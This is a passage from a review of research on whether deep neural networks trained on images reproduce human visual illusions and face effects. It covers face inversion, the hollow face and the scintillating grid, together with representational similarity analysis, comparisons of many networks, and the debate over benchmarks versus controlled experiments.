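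The training images matter as well. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* describes a version of AlexNet trained to name objects in images that contained no faces. This network showed no inversion effect. The following table compares these results.

| Study | Trained to | Faces in training | Result of inverting faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobs and colleagues | Identify faces | Upright | Worse at identity |
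| Dobs and colleagues | Identify faces | Inverted | Better at identity |
| Dobs and colleagues | Name objects, detect faces | As many as for identity | No human-like effect |
| *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* | Name objects | None | No effect |
| Zhao and colleagues | Name objects, then detect faces | None, then many | Worse at detection in four of five architectures |

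### The Thatcher effect needs no face training

The Thatcher effect appears in a much wider range of networks. Jacob and colleagues reported in 2021 that feedforward networks trained to recognise objects show it. Fukiage, whose study of 25 image and video generators is described in the section on denoising, measured it more closely, using altered faces shown both upright and with the whole picture inverted.

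Fukiage divided each drop in rated naturalness by the standard deviation of all the drops, and did the same with the models' increases in prediction error. On that scale, turning the eyes and mouth upside down lowered people's ratings by 2.73 when the face was upright and by 1.09 when it was inverted. The median increases in prediction error for the 25 generators were 2.24 and 0.84. Inverting the picture reduced the effect by about three fifths for both people and models.

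None of these generators was trained to identify people. Some were trained only on ImageNet, and the effect grew with model size. ImageNet includes many animal faces, so those models did have some relevant training. Several of the encoders that Fukiage tested for comparison also responded less to the altered features when the face was inverted.

These networks were all trained on photographs, which people nearly always take the right way up. That could be the whole cause of the effect, but none of these studies tested the possibility by training a model on inverted photographs.

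Strehle, Bendiksen and O’Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, tested whether networks use the configuration of a face by changing the spacing of the features in some faces and replacing the eyes or mouth in others. In two networks trained to identify people, changing the spacing altered the internal response more than replacing features did. A network trained only to identify people can therefore be sensitive to the layout of a face. Strehle and Tong (2025), in *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments*, describe the evidence on sensitivity to face shape as mixed, and report that the network they tested relied on shape in a human-like way.

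### A mask lit from above

The hollow-face illusion has a geometrical basis. Suppose a matte surface faces the viewer, and a distant lamp shines on it from an angle *φ* above the line of sight. Let *u* be the surface's slope, meaning how quickly it comes towards the viewer as one moves up the picture. If the surface slopes only vertically, its brightness is proportional to

(cos *φ* − *u* sin *φ*) / √(1 + *u*²)

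Pressing a face inside out reverses the sign of *u*, and moving the lamp from above to below reverses the sign of *φ*. Doing both leaves the brightness unchanged because the two minus signs cancel.

A forehead recedes towards the top, which we can represent as *u* = −0.5. With the lamp 45° above, its brightness is 0.95. In the hollow mask, *u* is +0.5 and the same lamp gives 0.32, which is also the brightness of an ordinary forehead lit from 45° below. Apart from cast shadows and perspective, a picture of a hollow mask lit from above is therefore the same as a picture of a normal face lit from below. People see the normal face, which means that their expectation that faces bulge outwards outweighs their expectation that light comes from overhead.

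Yildirim, Belledonne and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing*, tested whether a network would do the same. They used a graphics program that draws a face from 200 numbers for its shape, 200 for its skin texture, and angles for the head and the light. They trained a feedforward network, adapted from AlexNet, to recover those numbers from the picture. This objective is inverse rendering, which did well on the controversial faces in the second section.

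One group of people rated the height of the light, or the depth of the face, in pictures of faces that ranged in steps from normal through flat to fully hollow, always lit from above. A second group rated normal faces lit from nine different heights. People judged the light's height correctly for normal faces, but their estimates changed abruptly when the faces became hollow, and the network's estimates followed the same curve. People and the network also judged hollow faces to be flatter than normal ones.

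The network's error about the light is close to inevitable. Its training pictures showed only normal faces, so it had not learned to report a hollow one, and the faces were lit with equal probability from any height between 80° below and 80° above. This symmetry in the lighting doesn't explain the flattening, however, because Yildirim and colleagues compared each hollow face with a normal one lit from the direction that people wrongly perceived. The match on flattening is therefore better evidence for the model.

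A network trained to identify faces matched people's judgments significantly worse than the inverse-rendering network did, and for depth it was barely better than chance. Yildirim and colleagues trained both networks on equal numbers of pictures from the same program, but the networks differed in more than their objectives. The identity network used the larger VGG architecture and had already been trained on millions of photographs of real faces. The researchers also had to extract the light and depth from its internal activity, whereas the inverse-rendering network output the light directly. They concede that an ordinary network trained to estimate only lighting or depth might make the same errors.

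In their work on monkeys, they varied the training objective and architecture more systematically. Neurons in the face areas of macaque cortex respond in three stages: first mainly to the pose of the head, then similarly to mirror-image poses, and finally to the person regardless of pose. Across nine numbers that describe this progression, the correlation with the neural data was 0.96 for the inverse-rendering network and 0.36 for the identity network. In this case, reproducing the full pattern required both the objective and the architecture. Networks with the same feedforward architecture but trained to reconstruct images did not reproduce it, nor did networks without a fully connected layer between the convolutional layers and the output.

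### An explanation from the wiring of the eye

Other researchers attribute the inversion effect to the way the eye connects to the brain. The primary visual cortex contains a distorted map of the visual field, in which one axis corresponds roughly to distance from the centre of gaze and the other to the angle around it. *A Novel Explanation of the Inverted Face Effect* describes a convolutional network trained on face images distorted in the same way.

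Suppose a person looks at the centre of a face. Measured anticlockwise from the right, the eyes lie at 45° and 135° and the mouth at 270°. The map is a flat strip that runs from −90° to 270°, so the eyes are 90° apart on it. Turning the face upside down adds 180° to every angle, which puts the mouth at 90° and one eye at 225°. The other eye would be at 315°, past the end of the strip, so it appears at −45°. The eyes are now 270° apart with the mouth between them. If the strip had no ends, the whole pattern would slide along it, and a convolutional network can handle that shift.

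The model recognised 50% of familiar faces when they were upside down, whereas a standard convolutional network was almost at chance. People do better than chance with inverted faces, so inversion impairs the standard network more than it impairs people. The mapping disrupted a version of the model trained to be an expert on dogs, but it had much less effect on objects that the model learned only to sort into broad categories, so the explanation depends on the task as well as the mapping.

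In *The Model 2.0*, Cottrell argues from a model that the inversion effect begins in the primary visual cortex, long before any area specialised for faces. Gahl, Yuan and colleagues proposed an earlier version of this idea in *The face inversion effect and the anatomical mapping from the visual field*.

### Does optimisation explain why?

In 2023, Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs set out a way to answer the "why" question that Marr placed at the computational level. If networks optimised for a task show a human effect, and networks optimised for other tasks don't, then people probably show the effect because learning or evolution optimised them for that task. Kanwisher applies the same reasoning to anatomy. Networks trained on both faces and objects developed separate parts for each, and she told MIT News that the brain has a separate system for faces because "that is what an optimized solution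 looks like" (*An optimized solution for face recognition*).

The argument is attractive because it doesn't require the network to work like a brain. If every good solution to a problem has the same weakness, a brain that solves the problem will have it too, whatever its circuitry. The argument's predictions also differ between effects, which makes it testable. For instance, Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, found that the tendency to see faces in objects such as plug sockets appeared in networks optimised to recognise both faces and objects.

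The second half of the premise, that other networks lack the effect, is much harder to establish than the first. If ten copies of an object-trained network all lack it, one can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of such copies would have it (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Even this bound applies only to one architecture, image collection and readout. The premise fails for the Thatcher effect, which also appears in networks trained to name objects or remove noise. Anyone who attributes that illusion to a side effect of identifying faces would have to explain why these networks have it too.

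The task in the explanation may also be too narrow. Dobs and colleagues' car network suggests that any system that learns to tell apart similar things, all seen the same way up, will do badly when they are inverted. Dobs and colleagues conclude that the computations behind face recognition may not be so special. The human effect would then come from a fine-grained task combined with a world in which faces are usually upright.

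A trained network also cannot show whether learning or evolution optimised human face perception. Infants prefer to look at upright faces shortly after birth, before they have had much practice. Duchaine and colleagues studied a man born with his head oriented upside down, who lacks the usual advantage for upright faces. They attribute the normal advantage to both evolved mechanisms and experience.

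The argument is weakest for the hollow face, because the only comparison is with one kind of identity network, which also differed in architecture and pretraining. A stricter test would train separate copies of one architecture on the same rendered faces to report identity, lighting, depth or the full set of graphics settings. Another copy would learn the full settings from images that included correctly labelled hollow masks. If that copy lost the illusion on pictures with cast shadows or other cues to the true shape, the cause of the illusion would be the absence of hollow faces from the training images. The objective would then explain only why the network estimates depth and light at all.

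## Comparisons of many networks at once

Many of the experiments on gloss, motion and faces compared only a handful of networks, so their results may depend on which ones the researchers chose. Other groups have compared dozens or hundreds at once to find out whether the objective, the architecture or the training images generally matter most. Most of these studies measure alignment, which is how closely a network's responses to ordinary pictures match brain recordings or human judgments, and only a few test networks on illusions.

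### Comparing distances instead of units

A network's units don't correspond one-to-one with recording sites in a brain. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets round this by comparing how far apart two systems place the same pictures. Suppose four units of a network respond to four pictures like this:

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
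| Cat | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Truck | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The dissimilarity of two pictures is 1 minus the correlation between their rows. Dog and cat have a correlation of 0.8, so their dissimilarity is 0.2. Dog and truck have a correlation of −1, which gives the maximum of 2. The next table shows the network's six values above the diagonal and invented values for a brain region below it.

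| | Dog | Cat | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog** | 0 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| **Cat** | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| **Car** | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Truck** | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

RSA then ranks each set of six values and correlates the ranks. Dog and cat are the closest pair in the network, while car and truck are the closest pair in the brain region. The two rankings also differ on whether the car is nearer to the cat or the dog, but otherwise the order is the same, and the score is 0.89. Doubling every response or shuffling the units would not change the score.

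A model can score high on RSA by separating only broad groups. If it separated only pictures of animals from pictures of vehicles, with a dissimilarity of 0 within each group and 1 between them, it would score 0.83 without distinguishing a dog from a cat.

The main alternative to RSA is an encoding model. In their study of hearing, for example, Skrill and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of network units to each brain site. Encoding models are more forgiving than RSA because the fitting can give useful units more weight and the rest less.

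### One recipe, 2 to 1,000 classes

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, used RSA to test how detailed training labels need to be. Their main network resembled AlexNet and learned from about a million ImageNet photographs. One version learned the usual 1,000 categories, and the others learned between 2 and 64 broad classes. Only the labels and the size of the final layer differed between versions. They trained each version three times, from different random starting weights.

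To make the broad classes, the researchers ran every photograph through a pretrained network, such as AlexNet or CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. They found the direction along which the resulting codes varied most and split the photographs at the median. A second split, along the direction with the next most variation, gave four classes, and a third gave eight. An eight-class label contains at most three bits of information, compared with about ten for a 1,000-class label. The new networks started from random weights and got only these labels from the pretrained network.

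Mehta and Bonner compared the results with functional MRI responses from eight people, recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, and human similarity judgments. The judgments came from 4.7 million trials in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures. For each network, they chose the best layer on one set of images and reported its score on another, so that the choice would not inflate the score.

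Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched or beat the 1,000-class network in higher visual areas of both species, and clearly beat it on the similarity judgments. The network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes also scored higher on those judgments than every ready-made network in the comparison, including CLIP itself, though Mehta and Bonner did not test those differences for significance. Separate networks trained on only 10,000 photographs with coarse labels aligned better with the judgments than the 1,000-class network trained on all one million.

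The pattern held for ResNet-50, for ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) and for a vision transformer, with one training run per condition. Encoding models gave a more modest result for the brain data, with the coarse networks coming close to the 1,000-class network at 8 classes and equalling it by 32. The coarse networks' advantage on brain data therefore depends partly on RSA, but the finding that a few classes can be nearly enough does not.

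Among the large comparisons, this is the best evidence that the objective matters, because the networks had the same architecture and used the same images. But all of them learned to classify, so the experiment doesn't compare classification with reconstruction or prediction.

The coarse networks probably match human judgments better because they separate broad groups. People's judgments of the 1,854 test objects separate animals, food and vehicles sharply, and so do the coarse networks' responses. The eight-class network matched people better than the 1,000-class network did for 82% of the objects. But each object's score includes its distance from objects in every other group, so a higher score doesn't show that the network arranges animals relative to one another as people do. Mehta and Bonner accept that recognising many specific categories takes further learning.

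### What the labels have to contain

Coarse labels are not enough by themselves, because training can make a network less like the brain if its objective rewards the wrong distinctions. When Mehta and Bonner based the splits on raw pixel values, which mostly capture brightness and colour, the trained networks aligned with higher visual areas less well than a network with random weights.

The researchers also made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Training on these matched 1,000-class training on the human brain data and beat it on the judgments, but fell slightly short of training on the CLIP-derived classes. Classes taken from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, did less well. A network trained on them needed 10 classes to beat the 1,000-class network on the judgments and 57 to beat it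 on the brain data.

Eight classes worked best when they came from a network that had learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Each label conveys at most three bits about its image, but that limit doesn't apply to the knowledge used to draw the boundaries between classes. A developing brain would also need some source for such distinctions. Mehta and Bonner suggest reward signals or feedback from regions such as the amygdala and the thalamus, and point to evidence that the visual cortex of two-month-old infants already represents several high-level categories.

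### Networks that have learned nothing

Results differed in early visual areas. The untrained network aligned best with macaque primary visual cortex, and every trained network scored close to the untrained one in people's early visual areas. This suggests that the alignment comes from architecture. Even with random weights, a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture and pools neighbouring responses, which imposes some of the organisation of early vision.

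*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports that an untrained network scored 0.053 for alignment with the human primary visual cortex, compared with 0.022 for a trained one, when the test images were 224 pixels wide. The two did not differ at 32 pixels, the size used in training, so the untrained network's lead at 224 pixels doesn't show that training damages early layers. Both scores at 224 pixels are also very low.

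The evidence on higher areas is less settled. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (Cichy and colleagues, 2016) reported that architecture alone produced some similarity to the brain, but that only training on object categories made the order of a network's layers match the order of visual areas. Mehta and Bonner likewise found that untrained networks matched higher areas much less well than trained ones.

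But Bonner also wrote a 2025 study with Kazemian and Elmoznino that gives architecture a larger role. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they compared dozens of very wide, untrained networks with recordings from monkeys and people. Convolutional networks matched the recordings almost as well as classic pretrained networks did if they shrank the picture's spatial grid from layer to layer while adding more features. In their commentary *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, Wang and Ponce (2025) take this as a sign that structure alone can help explain alignment.

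The two results are compatible because the methods differ. Kazemian and colleagues fitted weighted sums of the units to the recordings, and a very wide random layer provides a huge number of features for the fit. RSA weights every unit equally, so useless features can mask useful ones.

In *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, random-weight networks aligned with brain data better than pretrained classifiers did under both RSA and regression. But an evolutionary search had selected their architectures for brain alignment, so brain data shaped the networks even though their weights were untrained.

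### Training images as a third factor

Mehta and Bonner held the training images fixed. Earlier studies in which the images varied often found that they mattered at least as much as the objective.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 kinds of altered picture, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. They measured error consistency, which is agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce. Suppose a person and a network are each right on 80% of images. If their errors are unrelated, they will be right together or wrong together on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²). If the actual figure is 84%, the error consistency is

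(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

On sketches, most networks made errors on the same images as one another, whatever their objective or architecture, but not on the same images as people. The errors of some networks trained on hundreds of millions of pictures were much closer to people's. More accurate networks also made more human-like errors on only five of the 17 image alterations, including sketches and silhouettes.

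Comparing networks with each other separated the effect of training images from that of architecture more directly. Two networks with the same architecture, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on photographs restyled as paintings, were less alike in which images they got wrong than two networks with different architectures trained on the same photographs. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that an image collection contains shortcuts, and that most networks trained on it learn the same ones.

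The number of training images does not fully explain how humanlike a network's errors are. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million pictures, was very accurate but made unhuman errors, while CLIP, trained on 400 million, made errors close to those of people. The two also differ in labels and objective. Small changes to the training images can be mistaken for an effect of the objective. Three networks trained without labels, using a method called SimCLR, handled some distortions unusually well, but networks trained with labels did just as well when their pictures had the same cropping, blurring and colour changes.

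Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) gave networks the odd-one-out task in *Human alignment of neural network representations*. In the example above, the network's closest pair is the dog and the cat, so its odd one out is the truck. Guessing would match people's choices a third of the time, and no model could exceed about 67% because people disagree with each other.

Copies of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives differed substantially in this score, while different architectures trained with the same objective scored about the same. Neither the number of weights nor accuracy on ImageNet predicted the score well, and the correlation with accuracy was only 0.10. Among networks trained without labels, those that learned to tell pictures apart did better than those that learned only to give similar codes to two versions of the same picture.

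After Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation of the networks' responses to some of the human choices, networks trained on captions or on billions of labelled pictures matched human choices most often, 60 to 61.5% of the time. Training on 6.6 billion images instead of 400 million hardly helped. Networks trained on EcoSet, a more natural-seeming image collection designed partly to bring networks closer to human perception, aligned less well than networks trained on ImageNet.

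In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) made controlled comparisons of how well 224 networks predicted responses in the human visual cortex. Networks with very different architectures or objectives did about equally well when other factors were held constant. The choice of training images made the largest and most consistent difference.

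| Study | Compared with | Larger effect | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | Errors on altered pictures | Training images | Learning without labels |
| Muttenthaler and colleagues | Similarity judgments | Objective, training images | Architecture, size |
| Conwell and colleagues | Human visual cortex | Training images | Architecture, objective |
| Mehta and Bonner | Higher visual areas, similarity judgments | Labels | Number of classes above about eight |

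The studies disagree about the objective partly because they use different measures, and a network can become more human-like by one measure while becoming less so by another. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) adds another measure, how well a network predicts the choices people make while learning a new task from pictures. All but one of 86 networks predicted those choices better than chance, and larger networks did better, unlike in the odd-one-out task. The ranking of networks resembled the rankings from two of four similarity tasks, but it was strongly negatively correlated with the ranking from ClickMe, a dataset of the parts of each picture that people find useful for recognition.

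Brain comparisons may also hide differences between networks. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that networks with different architectures, tasks and training images develop a common set of dimensions, which account for most of their similarity to the brain. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these dimensions barely changed its RSA score. If nearly every network learns the dimensions that matter for the score, changing the objective or the architecture will usually change the score little. Fitting networks to brain data reduces the differences further. Storrs and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, found that networks of many designs predicted responses in the human inferior temporal cortex well once they had been trained and fitted to brain data.

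### Brain-Score and accuracy

Brain-Score is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by how well they match data from dozens of neural and behavioural experiments. For recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, it fits each layer's units to the neurons' responses to some images, then tests the best layer on other images.

For years, networks that recognised objects better also scored better on these recordings. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this has stopped. At about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the best-aligned networks explained roughly half of the variance in the neurons' responses. Above that accuracy, the best scores began to fall. The researchers saw the same reversal in hundreds of networks from a public library, using recordings made while monkeys looked at different parts of each picture. EVA-02,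 a 2023 network more accurate than people, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

Among less accurate networks, they also found that higher accuracy and larger training sets went with better predictions. Among more accurate ones, nothing they measured explained the differences, including architecture, depth, number of weights and training images. Because these were ready-made networks, accuracy varied along with release date, size and training recipe, so the analysis can't show that accuracy itself causes the decline. Mehta and Bonner's controlled networks support a weaker claim, since their classification accuracy did not track their alignment and learning 1,000 classes brought no gain over learning a few.

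Linsley and colleagues suspect that accurate networks now rely on features people don't use. They compared ClickMe's maps of the features people use with maps of the pixels that most affect each network's decision. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched the human maps best, accounting for about half of their variance. More accurate networks matched them much less well, and some relied on backgrounds, textures and watermarks.

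The researchers then changed the training objective with a procedure they call harmonization, which trains a network to classify photographs while keeping its decision map close to the human one. Harmonized networks made more human-like decisions and better predicted the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex. Because the networks were trained to match human maps, that match can't explain why people use those parts of a picture, just as a network trained on human gloss settings can't explain why people misjudge gloss. The better prediction of neurons is stronger evidence, since the training included no neural data.

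### Does alignment predict illusions?

In the scintillating grid illusion, dark spots seem to flash inside white discs where the lines of a grid cross. In *Comparing Brain-Score and ImageNet performance with responses to the scintillating grid illusion*, Kraus, Verkerk and Keemink (2025) tested 51 networks for this illusion. They darkened the discs from white to black in steps of 5% and measured how far each network's internal representation of each picture was from its representation of the picture with white discs. Without the illusion, this distance should keep growing as the discs darken. If a network represents white discs as partly black, the distance should rise and then fall, because its representation of black discs should be closer to that of white discs than its representation of grey discs is. The researchers measured the size of the fall and subtracted the size of the fall for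 control pictures, which had no grid lines or had discs placed away from the crossings.

Of the 51 networks, 41 showed a significant effect. The strength of the effect had a correlation of −0.15 with Brain-Score and −0.06 with ImageNet accuracy. With so few networks, the true correlation with Brain-Score could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to +0.1, so a strong positive link is unlikely. No network scored high on both the illusion and Brain-Score. Architecture seemed to make a difference, because 7 of the 10 transformers without convolutions showed no strong effect.

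The link may be missing partly because brain benchmarks mostly use photographs, to which accurate networks respond in similar ways. A network could share the few dimensions that dominate those scores and still respond to a grid of discs quite differently from people. Mehta and Bonner's networks would allow a much better test, because those with the same architecture differ only in their labels and random starting weights. Running the scintillating grid through them would show whether the labels that improve alignment also strengthen the illusion.

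Zhang and Yoshida (2024), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks in Simulating Human Vision through Five Optical Illusions*, compared 12 pretrained networks with 13 men and found that no network matched people on everything. Two VGG and two DenseNet networks showed the Müller-Lyer illusion of length. People saw flicker in grids with dots in all four colours tested, but the networks showed almost no flicker effect on blue grids. When ranking shades by how closely they matched a coloured square among stripes, only two networks often gave the orders that people preferred.

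The VGG networks did well on length, although they rank below ResNets on Brain-Score. They rank higher on the brain hierarchy score, which rates how well the order of a network's layers matches the order of visual areas. All 12 networks had trained on large photograph collections such as ImageNet, so architecture probably explains much of the variation, though their training recipes may also have differed.

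Zhang and Yoshida's test for the Zöllner and Poggendorff illusions probably can't distinguish networks that have the illusions from networks that don't. The researchers compared each network's internal codes for the original figure and for a version that people had adjusted to look right, and counted similar codes as a sign of the illusion. All 12 networks gave similar codes. But the two versions differ only by a small shift or tilt of a line, so a network without the illusion would probably give similar codes too. The researchers concede that the Zöllner result doesn't establish an illusion.

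The readout affects results on size illusions too. Ward found no sign of the Ponzo illusion in VGG19. In this illusion, the upper of two equal lines looks longer between converging rails. People judged it 24% longer, while the network's choices followed no usable curve. But InceptionV3, a more complex classifier, did not differ significantly from people on the Müller-Lyer illusion. Ward proposes training networks to recognise objects in three dimensions or to navigate. If the Ponzo illusion appeared only after such training, that would suggest that people have it because of those tasks.

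Jang and Sinha (2025), in *Do deep neural networks perceive contextual visual illusions?*, used two methods to measure how ImageNet-trained networks represent a target's size. Responses at the target's location followed its physical size and were unaffected by its surroundings. When they decoded size from the pattern of activity across a layer, they found human-like biases in the deeper layers. The results are preliminary but suggest that a network can seem to lack an illusion because the experimenter looked at too few units.

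*Shared visual illusions between humans and artificial neural networks* (Benjamin, Qiu and colleagues, 2019) offers a reason why classifiers should have some illusions. Photographs contain more vertical and horizontal edges than slanted ones, and a system with limited capacity does best to represent common angles precisely and rare ones coarsely. The researchers measured this precision with Fisher information, here the squared rate at which the network's activity changes as a grating turns. In early layers of AlexNet, it followed the square of how common each angle is in natural images. If vertical edges are twice as common as slanted ones, Fisher information is four times as high for them, and the typical error is half as large.

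Uneven precision shifts estimates away from common angles. Suppose that near vertical, one unit of noise moves the estimate either 1° towards vertical or 2° away from it, because the code is coarser farther from vertical. If both are equally likely, the average estimate moves half a degree away from vertical. Benjamin and colleagues trained a small decoder to report orientation from the network's activity and found this human-like bias, which grew with noise.

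Small angles between lines are also common in natural scenes, and people see acute angles as wider than they are. The researchers used VGG16 to train another decoder on pictures of crossed lines. They then showed it the Zöllner and Hering figures, in which slanted lines make straight ones look tilted or bent. The decoder's errors were in the same direction as people's.

On this account, the illusion comes mainly from the training images, and almost any objective that requires information about all the angles should produce it. Benjamin and colleagues note that labels could change this. A task that depended on noticing angles near 45° would make the network represent those angles precisely, however rare they were. Training one architecture on upright photographs and on the same photographs turned by 45° could test the account. If the images are responsible, the orientation bias should also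 turn by 45°.

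## Whether a shared illusion shows a shared mechanism

A network making the same error as people can be evidence that both process images in the same way, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the researchers controlled. The table lists the main comparisons from the earlier sections and the readout each one used.

| Case | Held fixed | Varied on purpose | Also varied | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
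| Controversial photographs (Golan and colleagues) | Architecture, training images | Generative part of the objective | Alteration of each image before classifying it | Category probabilities |
| Gloss (Storrs and colleagues) | Training images, size of the code | Objective | Architecture | Distance from a boundary between glossy and matte |
| Gloss (Chang Ortega and colleagues) | Architecture, training images | Share of generative training | Nothing obvious | Same rule for every network |
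| Gloss (Morimoto and colleagues) | Architecture, training images | Training targets: true reflectance or human settings | Nothing obvious | The network's own output |
| Dungeon and gradient illusions (Gomez-Villa and colleagues) | Objective | Architecture | Possibly how well the network removes noise | Colours in the output image |
| Colour illusions (Ranka and Chopra) | Test pictures | Objective | Architecture, training images, input noise | Difference between two regions, in the best layer |
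| Rotating Snakes (Kirubeswaran and Storrs) | Objective, architecture, videos | Random starting weights | Nothing obvious | Optical flow between predicted frames |
| Motion aftereffect (Yakubovskaya and colleagues) | Test pictures | Network | Objective, architecture, training images | Position estimated from internal activity |
| Kanizsa square (Pang and colleagues) | Weights, objective, training images | Feedback on or off | Possibly the network's reliance on feedback | Category probabilities, brightness of the reconstruction |
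| Tilt illusion (Linsley and colleagues) | Objective, training photographs | Sideways and feedback connections | Number of weights | Orientation estimated by a small decoder |
| Face inversion (Dobs and colleagues) | Architecture | Objective | Training images, partly controlled | Accuracy at telling people apart |
| Hollow face (Yildirim and colleagues) | Source and number of rendered faces | Objective | Architecture, earlier training | Direct output for one network, decoded activity for the other |
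| Face similarity (Guo and colleagues) | Architecture | Objective, training images | Some combinations missing | Distance between internal responses |
| Coarse labels (Mehta and Bonner) | Architecture, training images | Number and kind of classes | Size of the final layer | Distance between internal responses |

The gloss experiments by Chang Ortega and Morimoto and the coarse-label experiment come closest to changing the training signal alone, and Pang's experiment is the cleanest test of architecture. None of the studies in the table combines several objectives with several architectures. Even a perfectly controlled comparison would show only what causes a network to make the error. Concluding that people make it for the same reason requires a further argument.

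### Benchmarks and controlled experiments

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue that most of the evidence that networks resemble human vision is of the wrong kind. It comes from benchmarks such as Brain-Score, whose images differ in shape, colour, texture and much else at once, so one can't tell from a good score which feature produced it. Accurate prediction also doesn't establish a shared mechanism, since a digital clock can predict a mechanical one perfectly even though the two work differently.

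In a simulation, Dujmović and colleagues added a small patch of pixels to photographs, with the patch's position indicating the object's category. A network trained on these pictures learned to classify them by the patch. When the researchers placed the patches so that the distances between them matched the distances between categories in recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, the network's RSA score against the cortex approached that of networks trained on natural photographs.

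Benchmark scores can also vary widely with the dataset used. One version of the network MobileNet scored 0.783 on one of Brain-Score's two datasets for the primary visual cortex and 0.245 on the other. Across networks, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.42.

Bowers and colleagues want to evaluate models with controlled experiments, which change one property of a picture to test a hypothesis. They particularly want severe tests, which a model would probably fail if it were wrong. For example, when a picture has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, people call it a cat, so a network that relies on texture will get it wrong. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) quotes a stronger version of their claim, that merely predicting the data better than a rival model doesn't meet even the weakest standard of evidence.

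Researchers replying to the critics accept much of their criticism. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, expect better images and learning procedures to fix the growing mismatch between the networks' strategies and those of humans. DiCarlo, Schrimpf and their co-authors object that the critics offer no better model and avoid public benchmarks.

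Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, make the most fundamental reply. They argue that networks can in principle implement any computation, so no experiment could refute them all. Each network expresses a particular hypothesis, and its failures help researchers form a better one. For instance, the discovery that many networks rely on texture led to training methods that make them rely more on shape. Golan and colleagues also argue against choosing between benchmarks and controlled experiments. Controlled experiments test precise questions but may miss what makes natural vision difficult, while benchmarks cover natural vision but may fail to separate rival explanations.

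Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reply in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* that they never proposed abandoning networks and that nobody thinks one model's failure refutes all of them. They complain that researchers overstate the similarity between networks and people, but they accept the gloss study by Storrs and colleagues as a success in a controlled experiment.

Illusion studies mostly control their images well, since an illusion usually comes with a control image that differs in one respect. They control the networks less well. In the gloss study, for example, objective and architecture varied together. If networks are used to express hypotheses, comparing two networks that differ in several ways tests several hypotheses at once.

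### Thirty findings and no ranking

*MindSet* (Biscione, Yin and colleagues, 2024) is a toolbox for controlled tests. It contains pictures for 30 findings from the psychology of vision, including illusions of size, tilt and lightness. It also includes software for three kinds of test. The first checks whether a network still recognises objects in altered pictures, such as line drawings. The second compares a network's internal responses to pairs of pictures. The third trains a small decoder to report a property, such as size, from the activity of a network with fixed weights.

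They demonstrated two of the tests on ResNet-152, a network trained to classify photographs:

- **Size.** A decoder learned to report the size of a red circle among white circles scattered at random. The researchers then showed it the Ebbinghaus figure. Its errors did not differ significantly between small and large surrounding circles, so they found no illusion.
- **Shape.** People easily match an unfamiliar blob to a version of it drawn only with changes in texture. ResNet-152's responses to two versions of the same blob were slightly more alike than its responses to different blobs, but mainly in its early layers. The effect shrank in later layers and vanished at the output, whereas people compute shape after the early stages of vision.

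These examples show how to use the toolbox on a single network and are not a survey. Biscione and colleagues do not combine the 30 results into one score because each tests a different hypothesis. An average could hide whether a network lacks a size illusion or fails to group textures.

It is also unclear which illusions a good model must reproduce. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, note that the strength of one illusion in a person poorly predicts the strength of another, and that some people don't experience certain illusions at all. They prefer to test models on crowding, in which an object becomes harder to identify when others surround it, because objects rarely appear alone and every visual system has to cope with clutter. Adding still more objects sometimes makes the first one easier to identify again. Many networks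 fail to reproduce this improvement, but adding a stage that separates objects can correct the failure.

The objection is weaker where people agree. In Morimoto and colleagues' gloss experiment, people's settings agreed closely, so a model has a stable pattern to reproduce. Responses to Rotating Snakes and the Fraser-Wilcox pattern vary, so a model should reproduce the range of human responses as well as the most common one.

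### Predicting and explaining

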